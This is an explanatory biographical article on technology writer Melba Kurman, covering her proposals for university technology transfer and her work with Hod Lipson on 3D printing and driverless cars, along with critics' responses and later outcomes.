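# Melba Kurman: technology writer and co-author of "Fabricated" and "Driverless"

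## Who is Melba Kurman, and what did she propose for university inventions?

Melba Kurman is an American technology writer and analyst best known for two books she wrote with Hod Lipson, a roboticist and engineering professor. "Fabricated" (2013) is about 3D printing, and "Driverless" (2016) is about self-driving cars. Before either book, she worked on technology transfer, which means moving inventions from university research into commercial or public use, usually by patenting and licensing them. She was the sole author of her published proposals on that subject.

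Most of what is known about Kurman's career comes from short author notes. According to the note in Lipson and Kurman's *Factory@Home* (2010), a report on small-scale manufacturing for the White House science office, she had worked for over 15 years in industry product development and university technology transfer. It also names her as president of Triple Helix Innovation, an independent consulting firm that helped universities and companies build technology transfer partnerships. The note in Lipson and Kurman's *Fabricated* (2013) adds that she had helped Cornell University, Microsoft and other organisations bring new technologies to market. She graduated from Cornell and the University of Illinois, and served in the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer programme.

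Neither note gives Kurman's job titles at Cornell or Microsoft, dates for any job or degree, or the date Triple Helix Innovation began. In a 2012 blog post, *Five Events That Will Shape University Technology Transfer*, she mentioned having worked in a university technology transfer office (TTO), which assesses, patents and licenses inventions made by staff and students. She did not name the university, though Cornell is a reasonable guess.

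Later biographies at Financial Sense, a finance site, and AbeBooks, a bookseller, also list "Tech Transfer 2.0", which they call Kurman's first book. It is about how universities manage their patents and spin off startups. Neither biography gives a publisher or year. The AbeBooks text is in Kurman's own voice and the other nearly repeats it, so they count as one source.

### From disclosure to licence

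A researcher who thinks she has invented something useful reports it to the TTO in an invention disclosure. The staff then judge whether the invention could make money. The University of Minnesota tells its researchers in *University Inventors* that technical merit is not enough, and that its office picks only inventions with reasonable commercial potential. A TTO typically files a provisional patent application for each invention it picks. This is a cheap placeholder that secures a filing date and leaves a year to file the full application. The TTO then looks for a company to take a licence, permission to use the invention in return for fees or royalties. US universities own most of these patents under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let them keep ownership of inventions from federally funded research.

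Most university inventions are never patented, and few earn much money. Ezell, Ostertag and Kann (2025), in *The Bayh-Dole Act's Role in Stimulating University-Led Regional Economic Growth*, count 554,000 disclosures at US universities from 1996 to 2020 and 141,000 US patents, or about one patent for every four disclosures. Patented inventions may go unlicensed, or earn little even when licensed. IPWatchdog's *The changing face of university technology transfer* (2017) reports that 77 out of 10,000 technologies, apparently at Stanford, ever earned more than $1 million. The University of California (2012) told its regents that a few blockbusters brought in most of its licensing revenue and that it was almost impossible to predict which inventions would succeed this way. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, reported in *University start-ups critical for improving technology transfer* that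 84% of universities ran technology transfer at a loss in 2012, which it said was a slightly better year than usual.

An office in that position has good reason to wait before it pays for a patent. To measure how often universities waited, Kurman compared the number of new inventions at each university in 2009 with the number of provisional applications. She estimated that about two-thirds of universities let over 60% of their inventions sit for a year or so before filing, and that only ten filed quickly on nearly everything. Her method is rough, because annual totals don't show how long any one invention went unfiled or whether anyone ever meant to patent it. But a large unpatented backlog is consistent with the national totals.

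### Plan B

Kurman had published her remedy a year earlier, in January 2011, in *Introducing the Free Market into University Technology Transfer Services*, a post for the blog Innovation Excellence that now sits on the Disruptor League site. She called it "Plan B" because it would add a second route to market and leave the TTO in place as the first. It would work like this:

1. The inventor describes the invention online, and the description goes straight into a database that anyone can search.
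2. The TTO has a right of first refusal. Within two to three months it must either commit to managing the invention or formally turn it down.
3. If the TTO declines, the inventor takes charge, though the university keeps title. She can do nothing, patent and license the invention herself, or choose a commercial agent.
4. An agent works on commission only. It pays for the patent, the marketing and any prototype, and can write its own licence terms, provided it accepts a fixed split of royalties: a third each for agent, inventor and university.
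5. Two years after disclosure, any invention that still has neither patent nor licence goes into the public domain, whoever was managing it. (Elsewhere in the post Kurman wrote "two or three years".) Users could sign an optional click-through licence confirming that the university had given up title and would not sue.

Throughout, the database would show each invention's status, its agent and the time since disclosure, so that anyone could see what was languishing.

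The first step creates a problem that Kurman did not discuss in the post. In most countries, an inventor who publishes before filing a patent application immediately loses the right to a patent, while US law allows a year's grace. An agent who arrived after the TTO's two or three months would be too late to patent the invention in Europe and would have nine or ten months left to file in the US. Somebody could file a provisional application before posting, but most universities put off that early expense. The same rule limits the effect of the last step, because an invention that has been online for two years with no application on file can no longer be patented. The release would matter mainly for software, which copyright protects without any filing.

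### Does everybody benefit?

Kurman ended her list of steps with "Everybody benefits." This seems roughly right for the inventor and the university, at least financially. They would collect two-thirds of the royalties on inventions that now earn nothing, and the agent would carry the costs.

The agent's side is harder. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a licence brings in $90,000 in royalties. Agent, inventor and university get $30,000 each. If the agent spent $30,000 on the patent and marketing, it has worked for nothing. If it spent $45,000, it has lost $15,000 on a deal that paid the other two $30,000 apiece. With expected royalties R and costs C, the agent's expected gain is R/3 − C, so it breaks even only when expected royalties are three times its costs. (An agent who could recover its costs before the split would break even much sooner, but Kurman wrote that agents "would assume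 all costs".)

R also has to cover the inventions that fail. An agent who spends $30,000 on each of ten inventions needs $900,000 in royalties from them combined. Only 77 in 10,000 earn $1 million, so this looks like a poor business unless the agent can find many modest successes or keep costs very low.

The agent would also be choosing from inventions the TTO had turned down. That matters less if no one can tell a good invention from a bad one at this stage, as Kurman thought and the University of California's experience suggests. The rejects should then contain nearly as many winners as the picks, which is a decent argument for giving them a second chance. But an agent who can't pick winners either would have to pay for a great many losers.

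*Back to the O.K. Corral*, a patent lawyer's article at Patents4Life, describes a partial precedent. Research Corporation Technologies paid patent costs itself and sought licensees for university inventions before most universities had their own licensing expertise. It had some major successes, but it could handle only so many proposals at once and insisted on owning whatever it took on. Kurman's agents would bear the same costs and own nothing. They would probably take the few inventions that were cheap to protect or already had a likely buyer, and most of the backlog would enter the public domain after its two years. That might still be better than leaving the inventions filed away, but it is a smaller improvement than a free market in commercialisation.

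### What readers objected

Four readers commented within two days. Jack Pincus made the most damaging point, which was that most university inventions go unused because they are "solutions in search of a problem". Government grants mostly pay for new knowledge, universities reward faculty for producing it, and much of it has no use in a product. Better agents would not change that. *Technology Transfer 2.0*, a Brookings article unconnected with Kurman's book, used almost the same phrase and concluded that TTOs should get involved when researchers are still applying for funds. Kurman blamed a shortage of staff and money in the TTO. Pincus accepted that this explained some cases, and the value of Plan B depends a lot on how many cases it explains.

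Andy Walsh, writing from Cambridge, said much of the approach already existed in Britain. Cambridge inventors could ask the university to assign an invention to them if their funding terms allowed it, and the university received a portion of any revenue. Glasgow had just begun giving away inventions it did not think commercially valuable, provided the user exploited them, the UK economy gained and the university got credit. A friendlier commenter from Leeds said the plan was close to practice there.

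Christopher Hill was blunter, saying that there was little new in the plan, that most US universities already worked this way, and that the Bayh-Dole Act embodied essentially the same model. He had a point about returning inventions to their inventors, since under the Act a university can decline title to an invention and the funding agency may then let the inventor keep it. Kurman also cited Stanford as already using a short first-refusal period. Hill's criticism applies less well to the rest of the plan, because universities usually keep disclosures confidential and do not release them on a timetable. But if he was right that the main mechanism already existed, his objection strengthens Pincus's, because the backlog had built up despite it.

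No reply from Kurman appears under the article.

### The Kauffman "free agent" proposal

Kurman distinguished Plan B from what she called the "controversial" model of the Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City charity that promotes entrepreneurship. In 2009 two of its staff, Robert Litan and Lesa Mitchell, sent the US Department of Commerce a memo proposing that professors be free to bypass their own TTO and license through any agency they liked. Universities would still own the inventions and collect the same royalties. *Harvard Business Review* put the proposal on its list of breakthrough ideas for 2010.

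Under the Kauffman scheme, a professor could take even her best invention elsewhere from the first day, whereas under Plan B she could do so only after the TTO had turned it down.

Kurman's version addresses several complaints that the lawyer at Patents4Life made about the memo. He asked who would pay for patents while the professor shopped around, and Kurman has the agent pay. He worried about two offices trying to license the same technology, and Plan B allows only one manager at a time. He asked what would stop outsiders from taking most of the royalties, and she fixed their share at a third. The Kauffman idea was meant to create competition, since a slow office would lose business to a faster one. Kurman's agents don't put that pressure on a TTO because they handle only the inventions it has already given up.

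Neither scheme had been tested in a trial. In *Kauffman on Bayh-Dole*, one blogger noted that agents already existed and that nothing in the Act prevented universities from using them, then asked whether anyone knew of a proof of concept. AUTM, the association of university technology managers, reported in *Free Agency* (2010) that the Commerce Department was collecting ideas but not endorsing any. By June 2010, when Mitchell testified to Congress, her three main proposals were a public "Innovation Exchange" for federally funded research, more pressure from funding agencies on universities to improve, and more money for proof-of-concept centres and commercialisation education. The exchange somewhat resembles Kurman's open database.

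### Her other posts, 2011 to 2013

Kurman's position moved towards Kauffman's over the next year and a half. In *Fund the Future, not the past* (2012) she compared two bills before Congress and described Plan B as "a modified version" of the foundation's model. By her account, the America Innovates Act would take 15% of the big federal agencies' research budgets and give it to university administrations through a new American Innovation Bank, while the Startup Act 2.0 would give commercialisation grants directly to faculty. She preferred the Startup Act 2.0. Plan B had given the TTO first claim on every invention, but she now wanted faculty to be free to choose whether to use it. She argued that if they still chose the TTO, that would be the best endorsement it could get.

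Kurman had three objections to the first bill. It counted patents as a measure of success, when far more knowledge leaves a university through papers, conferences, consulting and graduating students. It required individual researchers to apply jointly with their TTO. It also relied on an expert panel to pick promising inventions, which she thought nobody could do; she suggested, perhaps half seriously, handing out thousands of small grants almost at random. In the end she asked for money for pilot programmes, which is also the best answer to the complaint that free agency was untested. Neither bill became law.

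*The Diversity of University Tech Transfer Strategy* (2012) grew out of a two-day seminar with TTO directors at the University of Utah. In it, Kurman argued that a method that suits a major medical centre will fail at a small teaching university, and that national policy obscures such differences. She warned against managing "towards the home run" and reported that most of the directors preferred many quick licences to seeking one big earner. One director collected professors' unfunded grant proposals and showed them to companies that might pay for the work. Kurman's argument about differences between universities is somewhat at odds with Plan B, which has one royalty split and one deadline for every campus.

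Kurman's January 2012 post *Five Events* shows why she distrusted a single gatekeeper. It describes an experiment in which the researcher Scott Shane showed 239 licensing staff at 88 universities identical invention disclosures, some with a woman's name and photograph and some with a man's. Staff of both sexes were significantly more likely to say they would dissuade the woman from starting a company. The post also discusses *Stanford v. Roche*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court held that universities do not automatically own what their researchers invent. Many universities responded by tightening their employment contracts. Kurman wished they had first asked whether a different approach might get more research to market.

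*Posts by Melba Kurman* summarises two of Kurman's later pieces about people who start companies. In one, she proposed that universities help pay for health insurance at startups that license a university patent, and thought the new federal health care law made it a good time to begin. The idea is practical and addresses a cost that may keep a researcher in a salaried job. She wanted more university startups, but in the other piece, "Preaching the Gospel of Entrepreneurship", she mocked the belief that big companies were finished and that economic salvation awaited anyone who embraced entrepreneurship.

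### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The debate has since shifted from who should license an invention to who should build a company around it. Timothy Faley, whose paper Coughter summarises in *Adapting tech transfer for the 21st Century*, argues that the patent-and-license model is increasingly obsolete because large companies now prefer to buy startups that have already proved themselves in the market. He wants TTOs to find promising research early, form companies and help them raise money. NYU's *Betting on the Founder* likewise urges universities to invest in people ahead of patents. Coughter suggests that TTOs could leave company-building to outside venture organisations, which is closer to Kurman's division of labour. Ezell and colleagues defend the existing system by citing results that include 18,000 startups from 1996 to 2020. In May 2026, UIIN's *Rewiring Tech Transfer* reported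 that university inventions most often lack validation and experienced business leadership. If that is right, a commission agent would have to pay for much more than a patent, and the threefold hurdle in Plan B would rise with those costs.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called for the government to take half the patent earnings from university inventions that federal research money had helped to produce, saying that the government got no return on that money. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied in *Comments to OSTP Regarding Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) that the public already benefits through new drugs, vaccines and other products. The Association of American Universities adds that the law already requires universities to put licensing income back into research, training and the costs of technology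 transfer, and that most university patents earn little. Lutnick's proposal would therefore raise most of its money from the few patents that earn a lot.

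## What did Kurman and Lipson say about 3D printing?

Kurman's co-author, Hod Lipson, taught at Cornell for 14 years before moving to Columbia University in 2015. In 2006 he and a graduate student, Evan Malone, created Fab@Home, a 3D printer whose designs anyone could copy, improve or sell. It cost about $1,600 as a kit. The printer pushed material through a plastic syringe, so it could print with almost anything soft enough, including food.

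The pair's earliest known joint work is *Factory@Home*, a December 2010 report on 3D printing for the White House. They probably connected through Cornell, since both had ties to the university. According to the author note in *Fabricated*, which they finished in 2012, Kurman had become interested in 3D printing two years earlier, when she noticed that one machine could make dental crowns, coffee tables and metal machine parts. She was therefore quite new to the subject when they wrote *Factory@Home*, while Lipson had been building printers for years. In the same note, explaining complex technologies in everyday language is described as her passion. It seems reasonable to guess that he supplied most of the engineering and she did much of the explaining, but they never divided the credit that way in print.

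### How a 3D printer works

A print begins with a design file that describes an object's shape. Software cuts that shape into thin horizontal slices. The printer lays down the first slice as a flat layer of material, lets it harden, and builds the next one on top, until the object is complete. Most cheap machines squeeze melted plastic through a moving nozzle. Others spread out a powder and use a laser or glue to bind only the parts that belong to the slice. A job can take from hours to days.

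A 3D printer builds the inside of an object along with the outside, so it can make shapes that a mould or a cutting tool can't, such as sealed hollows or gears that are already interlocked. Some machines can also combine materials in one job, such as soft bristles in a hard plastic brush. But in 2010 Lipson and Kurman judged even industrial printers too slow for anything beyond small batches.

### Factory@Home

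The report gives its authors' views and was never official White House policy. It covers laser cutters, milling machines and computer-guided sewing machines as well as printers. Lipson and Kurman called the field personal manufacturing, meaning that people would use small computer-controlled machines to make goods at home, at school or in a small business.

Their main comparison was between personal manufacturing and the personal computing of the 1970s, when hobbyists assembled kits and there was almost no software for anyone else. They thought a "chicken and egg" problem was holding personal manufacturing back. Few people owned a machine, so companies had little reason to write easy design software or sell designs, and without such software and designs, few people had any reason to buy a machine. They thought government could solve this problem by investing early.

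The comparison is fair for the hobbyist stage but works less well for what came next. A home computer did things that nothing else in the house could do, while a home 3D printer mostly makes things that shops already sell for less. A simpler explanation for the standoff may be that most people did not need the product. Lipson and Kurman came close to this point when they warned that customers would go back to mass-produced goods if custom ones cost too much.

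Shareable, a magazine about the sharing economy, wrote favourably about the report and described its 20 recommendations as mostly about education and public access to equipment. The most ambitious recommendation was a manufacturing lab in every school. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was planning to put printers in 1,000 high schools, and Lipson and Kurman wanted to extend the programme to every public school by 2015 if it went well. They estimated that there were 98,000 schools and that a basic printer cost about $1,000. A dozen printers per school would therefore cost almost $1.2 billion, and they expected the machines to need replacing every two or three years.

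Kurman and Lipson knew that schools had handled computers badly. Many kept a few machines locked in a computer lab, and teachers had neither the training nor the time to use them. Their proposals for 3D printing included ready-made lessons and a paid three-day summer workshop for teachers. They admitted that the evidence that 3D printers help pupils learn was "spotty anecdotal data", and asked for a long-term controlled study alongside the proposed labs, though it would have been more useful beforehand.

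Other recommendations concerned standards. If one company's file format or machine parts took over the market, that company could charge what it liked, and hobbyists and poorer users would lose access to cheap tools. Lipson and Kurman therefore wanted published specifications for hardware and a common format for design files. They also wanted the government to demand open design files for the unclassified goods it buys, so that small manufacturers could bid to make the parts.

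Kurman and Lipson were vaguer about safety. They asked the government to revisit existing rules but did not propose new ones. The existing rules depend on a regulator being able to oversee a limited number of manufacturers, and they stop working when anyone can make a product.

### Safe harbour and micropatents

The two most original proposals concerned intellectual property. A "safe harbour" is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they act in good faith. Lipson and Kurman wanted one for anyone who prints a single copy of something and for "aggregators", the websites that host designs or print them for customers. A small workshop that makes one replacement part can't afford a patent search first, and it may infringe a patent without knowing the patent exists. The US also lacked the kind of exemption for private, non-commercial copying found in Europe. US copyright law already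 protected websites that removed infringing files on request, but patent law had no equivalent.

The proposal would also have suited some of the people who helped with the report. Lipson and Kurman thanked staff at Materialise, a Belgian 3D printing company that ran an aggregator, for suggesting recommendations. This does not make the proposal wrong, but patent owners would probably have suggested a different one.

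Micropatents were meant for inventors who can't spend tens of thousands of dollars and wait two or three years for an ordinary patent. An inventor would pay a few hundred dollars and file a description of something she had already built and used. The government would date it and publish it at once, without checking whether the idea was new or obvious. She would then have an exclusive right for perhaps five years in one narrow field. Experts and courts would examine the claim only if someone disputed it. Since few patents are ever licensed or tested in court, Lipson and Kurman expected this to save a lot of money.

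They anticipated the objection that thousands of small rights would create gridlock, and replied that the rights would be short, narrow and limited to inventions in use. This helps, but micropatents would still have moved the cost of checking from the patent office to everybody else, including the small workshop that could not afford a patent search in the first place. Without a strong safe harbour, they could have left that workshop worse off. Immediate publication would also have caused the same trouble with European patents as Kurman's "Plan B". Australia had a fairly similar right, the innovation patent, which it granted without full examination and closed to new applications in 2021.

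Few of the 20 recommendations became policy in a recognisable form. Congress did not pass the National Fab Lab Network Act of 2010, which Lipson and Kurman had endorsed and which would have set up one community workshop for every 700,000 people. The US has created neither micropatents nor a patent safe harbour for home printing, and it did not put a lab in every school by 2015. There was more progress on standards, as the standards body ASTM published an open file format for 3D printing in 2011, though that work had begun before the report and many users stayed with an older format.

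### "Fabricated"

Mary James, an editor at Wiley, came up with the idea for "Fabricated". Lipson and Kurman interviewed more than 20 experts and wrote the book in what they called "nine feverish months". They decided against a practical manual because it would soon be out of date.

In their preface, Kurman and Lipson explain that they use "we" for new insights and "I" for past experiences, and that "I" may be either of them. This often makes it hard to tell what Kurman herself thought. In the second chapter, "I" is a student in an engineering class in the late 1980s when a salesman from a company called Cubital bursts in with a set of printed gears. This is almost certainly Lipson, because he was studying mechanical engineering in Israel at the time and Cubital was an Israeli company. Most passages offer no such clue, so it is safest to credit the book's arguments to both.

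The economic argument is that 3D printing costs less than factory production when only a few copies are needed. Factories spend heavily on tooling before they produce anything, then make each copy cheaply. A printer needs almost no tooling, but every copy costs about the same as the first. *Factory@Home* had used the example of Mark Kendrick, who designs parts for model trains that cost about $25 each to print. If a hypothetical factory needed $12,000 of tooling to make the same part for $1, ten factory-made copies would cost $1,201 each, and 10,000 would cost $2.20 each. The two methods would cost the same at 500 copies, because $12,000 divided by the $24 saved on each copy is 500, and printing would cost less for any smaller number.

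Lipson and Kurman developed this into ten principles of 3D printing. The most important are that complexity is free and variety is free. An ornate shape is no harder to print than a plain one of the same size, and ten different objects need no more tooling than ten identical ones. The other eight are that printing needs no assembly, lead time or manufacturing skill and removes most limits on design, and that printers fit into a small space, leave less waste, blend materials and copy objects precisely.

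These claims work better as a list of printing's strengths than as literal rules. "Free" means that complexity adds no cost, though the object itself may still be expensive. The claim about skill is the weakest, since somebody has to design the object, and *Factory@Home* had described design software as costly and slow to learn.

*Fabricated* opens with a story set a few decades from now. A food printer adjusts a diabetic's muffins to the blood sugar reading from a skin implant, a crane prints the neighbour's house, and a child chooses a toothbrush design for 99 cents. The narrator investigates a black market in printed organs, where most work well but some patients have died from bad design files or dirty workshops. Lipson and Kurman later told the blogger Skip Prichard that all these ideas had already worked to some extent in a laboratory, and that the technology needed viable business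 models rather than fundamental breakthroughs.

Kurman and Lipson wrote at length about what could go wrong. People might print weapons, drugs or unsafe parts. In one example, an amateur prints a steering wheel and sells it online, and the buyer dies when it comes loose at high speed. Existing law gave no easy way to decide whether the fault lay with the designer, the seller, the website, or the maker of the car, the printer or the material. They also predicted that intellectual property law would be "brought to its knees" and that people would litter the environment with printed novelties they soon threw away. In its review, getAbstract called *Fabricated* "a fascinating celebration" of the technology and credited it with making the drawbacks clear, which seems about right.

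### Talks and articles

In the summer of 2013, Kurman and Lipson went to China for an eight-day book tour. Kurman (2013), in *"Fabricated" is Hot Off the Press in China*, wrote that CITIC Press's translation had been among the country's top-selling business and economics books for several weeks. They also spoke at one of China's first 3D printing conferences, which four government ministries sponsored. Kurman was struck by how openly officials discussed rising wages and pollution, and by a ten-foot titanium aircraft part that Huang Weidong's team had printed at Northwestern Polytechnical University. She thought China would soon lose low-skilled factory jobs to automation, as the US had, and would need new kinds of business to replace them.

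The trip led to an article for Live Science, *How 3D Printing Will Transform Chinese Manufacturing*. Terry Gou, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had called 3D printing a gimmick, and Kurman and Lipson conceded that he had a point, because printers would not replace factories in China or anywhere else. They expected printers to spread in medicine, dentistry and aerospace, where customers pay extra for a custom part, and to help designers test products before mass production.

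A set of videos for the website Big Think made a similar point. One line reads "Mass manufacturing is absolutely here to stay", and another rejects the idea of an economy in which everybody is a designer. Big Think's *Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman* prints these lines under both names, so they can't be credited to Kurman alone. They are more cautious than *Factory@Home*, which had predicted that personal manufacturing would move from hobbyists to the mainstream.

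Kurman and Lipson also changed their minds about whether 3D printing is good for the environment. In 2010 they had called personal manufacturing less polluting than mass production and asked for tax breaks on that basis. In *Is Eco-Friendly 3D Printing a Myth?*, published in 2013, they called such optimism naive, without mentioning that they had shared it. They cited research at Loughborough University in which industrial printers that melt plastic used 50 to 100 times as much electricity as injection moulding to make an object of the same weight. The printers also left behind plastic that was often too degraded to reuse. Another study found that five desktop printers running in an office gave off ultrafine particles at levels similar to indoor cooking, and Kurman and Lipson advised readers to open a window.

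Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Michigan Technological University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about energy. Michigan Tech's *3D Printing* reports his finding that printing things uses less energy than making them in a factory and shipping them to a warehouse. The two results are compatible because the Loughborough comparison covered only manufacturing, while Pearce included transport. A group of mechanical engineers at Berkeley supports Kurman and Lipson on waste. One of them wrote in Trellis' *Is 3D printing an environmental win?* that 3D printing does not mean zero waste. Kurman and Lipson's conclusion, which still looks like the best short answer, was that nothing about 3D printing is innately green and that the result depends on how people use it.

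Kurman's most distinctive work on 3D printing was about intellectual property, and she wrote it alone. "Carrots, Not Sticks" appeared in 2014 in the first issue of *3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing*, a journal that Lipson edited. She argued that infringement would affect only a few industries, and only gradually, because printing was slow, objects were harder to copy than songs, and home printers used one material at a time and couldn't compete with mass production. This was a milder forecast than the one she had put her name to a year earlier, that 3D printing would bring intellectual property law to its knees.

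Patent lawyer John Hornick (2015) disagreed, replying in *3D Printing and Public Policy* that her reasons described temporary shortcomings. He expected capable printers in most homes, thousands of independent print shops, and so much copying out of sight that the law would become largely irrelevant. But he agreed with her about what lawmakers should do. In a briefing to Congress in August 2014, Kurman had warned against laws designed to protect established businesses and said the right legal framework would speed up a 3D printed economy. In *Popular Mechanics* that June, she and Lipson had also advised companies not to wage "quixotic IP battles against their own customers".

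### How have the forecasts held up?

Home printers became cheap, as Lipson and Kurman expected. MakerBot's basic kit cost about $950 in 2010. In *3D Printing*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Sargent and Schwartz (2019) found that prices for consumer 3D printers had fallen by about 80% in a decade. By the mid-2020s, a beginner could buy a ready-to-use machine for around $200. Free designs are plentiful and design software is easier to use. Yet most households don't own a 3D printer, and those that do mainly treat it as a hobby. The "chicken and egg" problem has largely gone away, but the expected mass market hasn't followed, which suggests that weak demand was the larger obstacle.

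In his dispute with Kurman, Hornick was right that some of her reasons would become outdated, since home printers are now much faster and many can print in several colours or materials. But she has been right about the outcome so far. Home printing still can't compete with mass production on price, which seems to have mattered more than her other reasons.

Kurman and Lipson's best forecast was for industry. Printed hearing aids and moulds for dental aligners are routine, and Sargent and Schwartz described industrial printing as increasingly essential to US manufacturing. In the opening story of *Fabricated*, the narrator's husband runs a small firm that prints fuel injector parts for aircraft as part of a network of similar firms. General Electric did begin printing fuel nozzles for jet engines and had made 100,000 by 2021, but in its own factory in Alabama, so Kurman and Lipson were almost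 exactly right about the product but wrong about the kind of company that would make it. They were also right that China would catch up quickly, and Chinese brands now dominate the market for home 3D printers.

Bioprinting has moved more slowly than their remark about business models implied. In 2022 surgeons in Texas gave a woman an outer ear printed with her own cartilage cells, which is close to what Lipson and Kurman said researchers could already do in the laboratory. A heart or kidney is much harder to print because thick tissue dies without a fine network of blood vessels, and printing that network at full size is a scientific problem as well as a commercial one. Their story was set decades ahead, so it could still come true.

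Printed guns arrived sooner. *Factory@Home* included a picture of a printed handgun with a metal barrel and warned that people would make their own guns once designs were available. In May 2013, three months after *Fabricated* came out, a Texas group called Defense Distributed fired a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic and put the files online. In December 2024, police said that a man arrested over the killing of a US health insurance executive had been carrying a partly printed pistol.

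## What did Kurman and Lipson say about driverless cars?

In September 2016, MIT Press published "Driverless", a book for general readers about how self-driving cars work and how they might change cities, jobs and the car industry. Kurman and Lipson thought the technology was nearly ready and that carmakers and governments were further behind. Penguin Random House's summary begins with a car that Google built in 2014 without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and compares the task ahead to the Apollo moon programme.

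Kurman and Lipson also wrote an article together, Mechanix Illustrated's *Intelligent Cars* (2019). It probably dates from around the time of the book, since it still describes the cars as Google's, and Google moved them to a separate company, Waymo, at the end of 2016. Jaffe (2016) interviewed Lipson alone for Columbia Magazine, and the dates and safety figures in that interview are his. Kurman seems to have published little or nothing on driverless cars under her name alone, so it is hard to say where her views differed from Lipson's.

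### Why cars could not see

Engineers have long known how to keep a car in its lane and plan a route from New York to Washington. Lipson told Jaffe that the unsolved part was everything in between, such as merging into traffic, or braking for a child who runs after a ball but not for a shadow.

That work depends on machine perception, which is software's ability to identify and locate objects from sensor data. A digital camera records the light at each point on a grid as a number, so the software starts with only an array of numbers. For decades most researchers used rule-based software, which follows instructions that people write for each kind of situation. A programmer can write "brake if there is a rock ahead", but the rule is useless until the software can tell that a patch of dark pixels is a rock and not a plastic bag. Savirimuthu, a law lecturer at Liverpool who reviewed the book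 for the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes its argument that without a reliable way to classify every object, nobody can write rules for how the car should respond.

Rules also can't cover every situation a car will meet. Chess has a fixed set of moves, but streets keep producing what roboticists call corner cases, situations no programmer anticipated. In their article, Kurman and Lipson wrote that pioneers were still using rule-based vision software in 2007, and that it was "wooden and inflexible". This slightly oversimplifies the history, since Stanford's car in the US military's early robot races already used some machine learning to classify terrain, according to Waymo (2019). But Waymo agreed with them about the turning point, which it put at 2012 and 2013.

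### How deep learning helped

Deep learning means training a many-layered neural network on examples, so that it learns to recognise patterns without hand-written rules. The method works roughly like this:

1. People collect a large number of images and label what is in them, such as "cyclist" or "stop sign". For driving, they usually mark where each object is as well.
2. The network takes in an image as numbers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using adjustable values called weights. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger shapes.
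3. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. An untrained network might give a picture of a cyclist 60% for "pedestrian" and 30% for "cyclist".
4. The training algorithm compares the scores with the correct label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it.
5. After many repetitions, engineers test the network on images that it did not see in training.

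On the road, the network's weights normally stay fixed. The network takes in camera images and outputs labels and positions. Other software combines these with distances from radar and lidar (a sensor that times the return of laser pulses) and the car's place on a stored map. It then picks a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

Kurman and Lipson dated the breakthrough to an image recognition contest in 2012. A network from the University of Toronto labelled pictures with 85% accuracy and made roughly half as many errors as its competitors. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Three years later, the winning network beat the human score. These results explain the excitement, but driving is much harder than labelling photographs because a car has to find every important object in a moving scene and predict what each will do next.

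A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 showed the difference. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path.

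### How accurate does a car have to be?

"Driverless" recounts an exchange between George Hotz, a hacker who was building his own self-driving system, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Hotz thought people could fairly easily assemble a kit that would make a car drive itself very accurately. Musk replied that 99% accuracy was easy to reach but that a car needed 99.9999%.

Suppose a car makes one judgement a second, or 3,600 an hour. At 99% accuracy it makes 36 errors an hour, while at 99.9999% it makes one about every 278 hours, which is over 19,000 miles at 70 miles an hour. This calculation is simplified, because real software judges a scene many times a second, most errors do no harm, and the software often corrects a mistake when it processes a later image. Errors also come in clusters, because whatever confuses the software in one image will probably still be there in the next.

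Lipson proposed a standard that is easier to measure. He told Jaffe that governments should let a car drive freely once it could go 400,000 miles between collisions, which he said was twice as good as the average human. He called this "a fairly simple proposition" and could not understand the delay.

A car that drove 1.2 million miles without a collision would meet the standard with about 95% confidence. Deaths are much rarer. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. A major software update could also make the earlier miles less informative. In *Op-Ed About Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) argued that the cars needed a lot more testing before anyone deployed them widely, which seems right given the RAND figure.

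### Driver assistance or full autonomy?

Driver assistance is automation that helps a human who remains responsible for watching the road. Full autonomy means no human has to supervise or take over. Most carmakers expected to get from driver assistance to full autonomy by adding features until the driver had nothing left to do. getAbstract's *Driverless* reports that Kurman and Lipson called this expectation a fallacy.

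One of their arguments against the gradual route, made in the joint article, was that carmakers buy braking, parking and lane-keeping software from different suppliers, who don't design the pieces to work together. The pieces exchange data fast enough to help a human driver but too slowly for a car that makes all its own decisions. This was a good description of cars at the time, but it is a weak argument against the gradual route in general, because a company can write all its software itself, as Tesla largely does.

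Their other reason, human attention, has held up better. A driver with nothing to do stops watching, and the better the system is, the less often anything happens to regain her attention. Lipson compared this to plane crashes in which the autopilot returned control to pilots who weren't ready. He also cited a fatal crash earlier in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove into a white lorry that neither the software nor the driver had detected against a bright sky. In the Uber crash, the woman employed to supervise the car had been watching a television programme on her phone.

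Kurman and Lipson also warned that carmakers might lobby for a gradual approach in the name of safety, to gain time to catch up in robotics.

There is a reasonable case for the gradual route. Some driver assistance already saves lives, and automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. Sales pay for further research, and cars on the road collect examples of the unusual situations that software needs to learn to handle. Many researchers also saw no alternative for the time being. Inside Science's *Caution* (2018) reported their view that people would still have to monitor the road and the automation in the near future.

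Kurman and Lipson's argument applies best to systems that do nearly all the driving. Emergency braking leaves the driver as busy as before, so it doesn't have the same problem.

### Smart roads

The book has a chapter against smart highways, which communicate with the cars on them. General Motors had promoted the idea since the 1930s, and Lipson said it had always cost too much per mile. Inside Higher Ed notes that Kurman and Lipson were equally critical of government plans to put communication beacons in cars. They preferred to put the intelligence in the car, so that it would need no more from the road than a human driver does.

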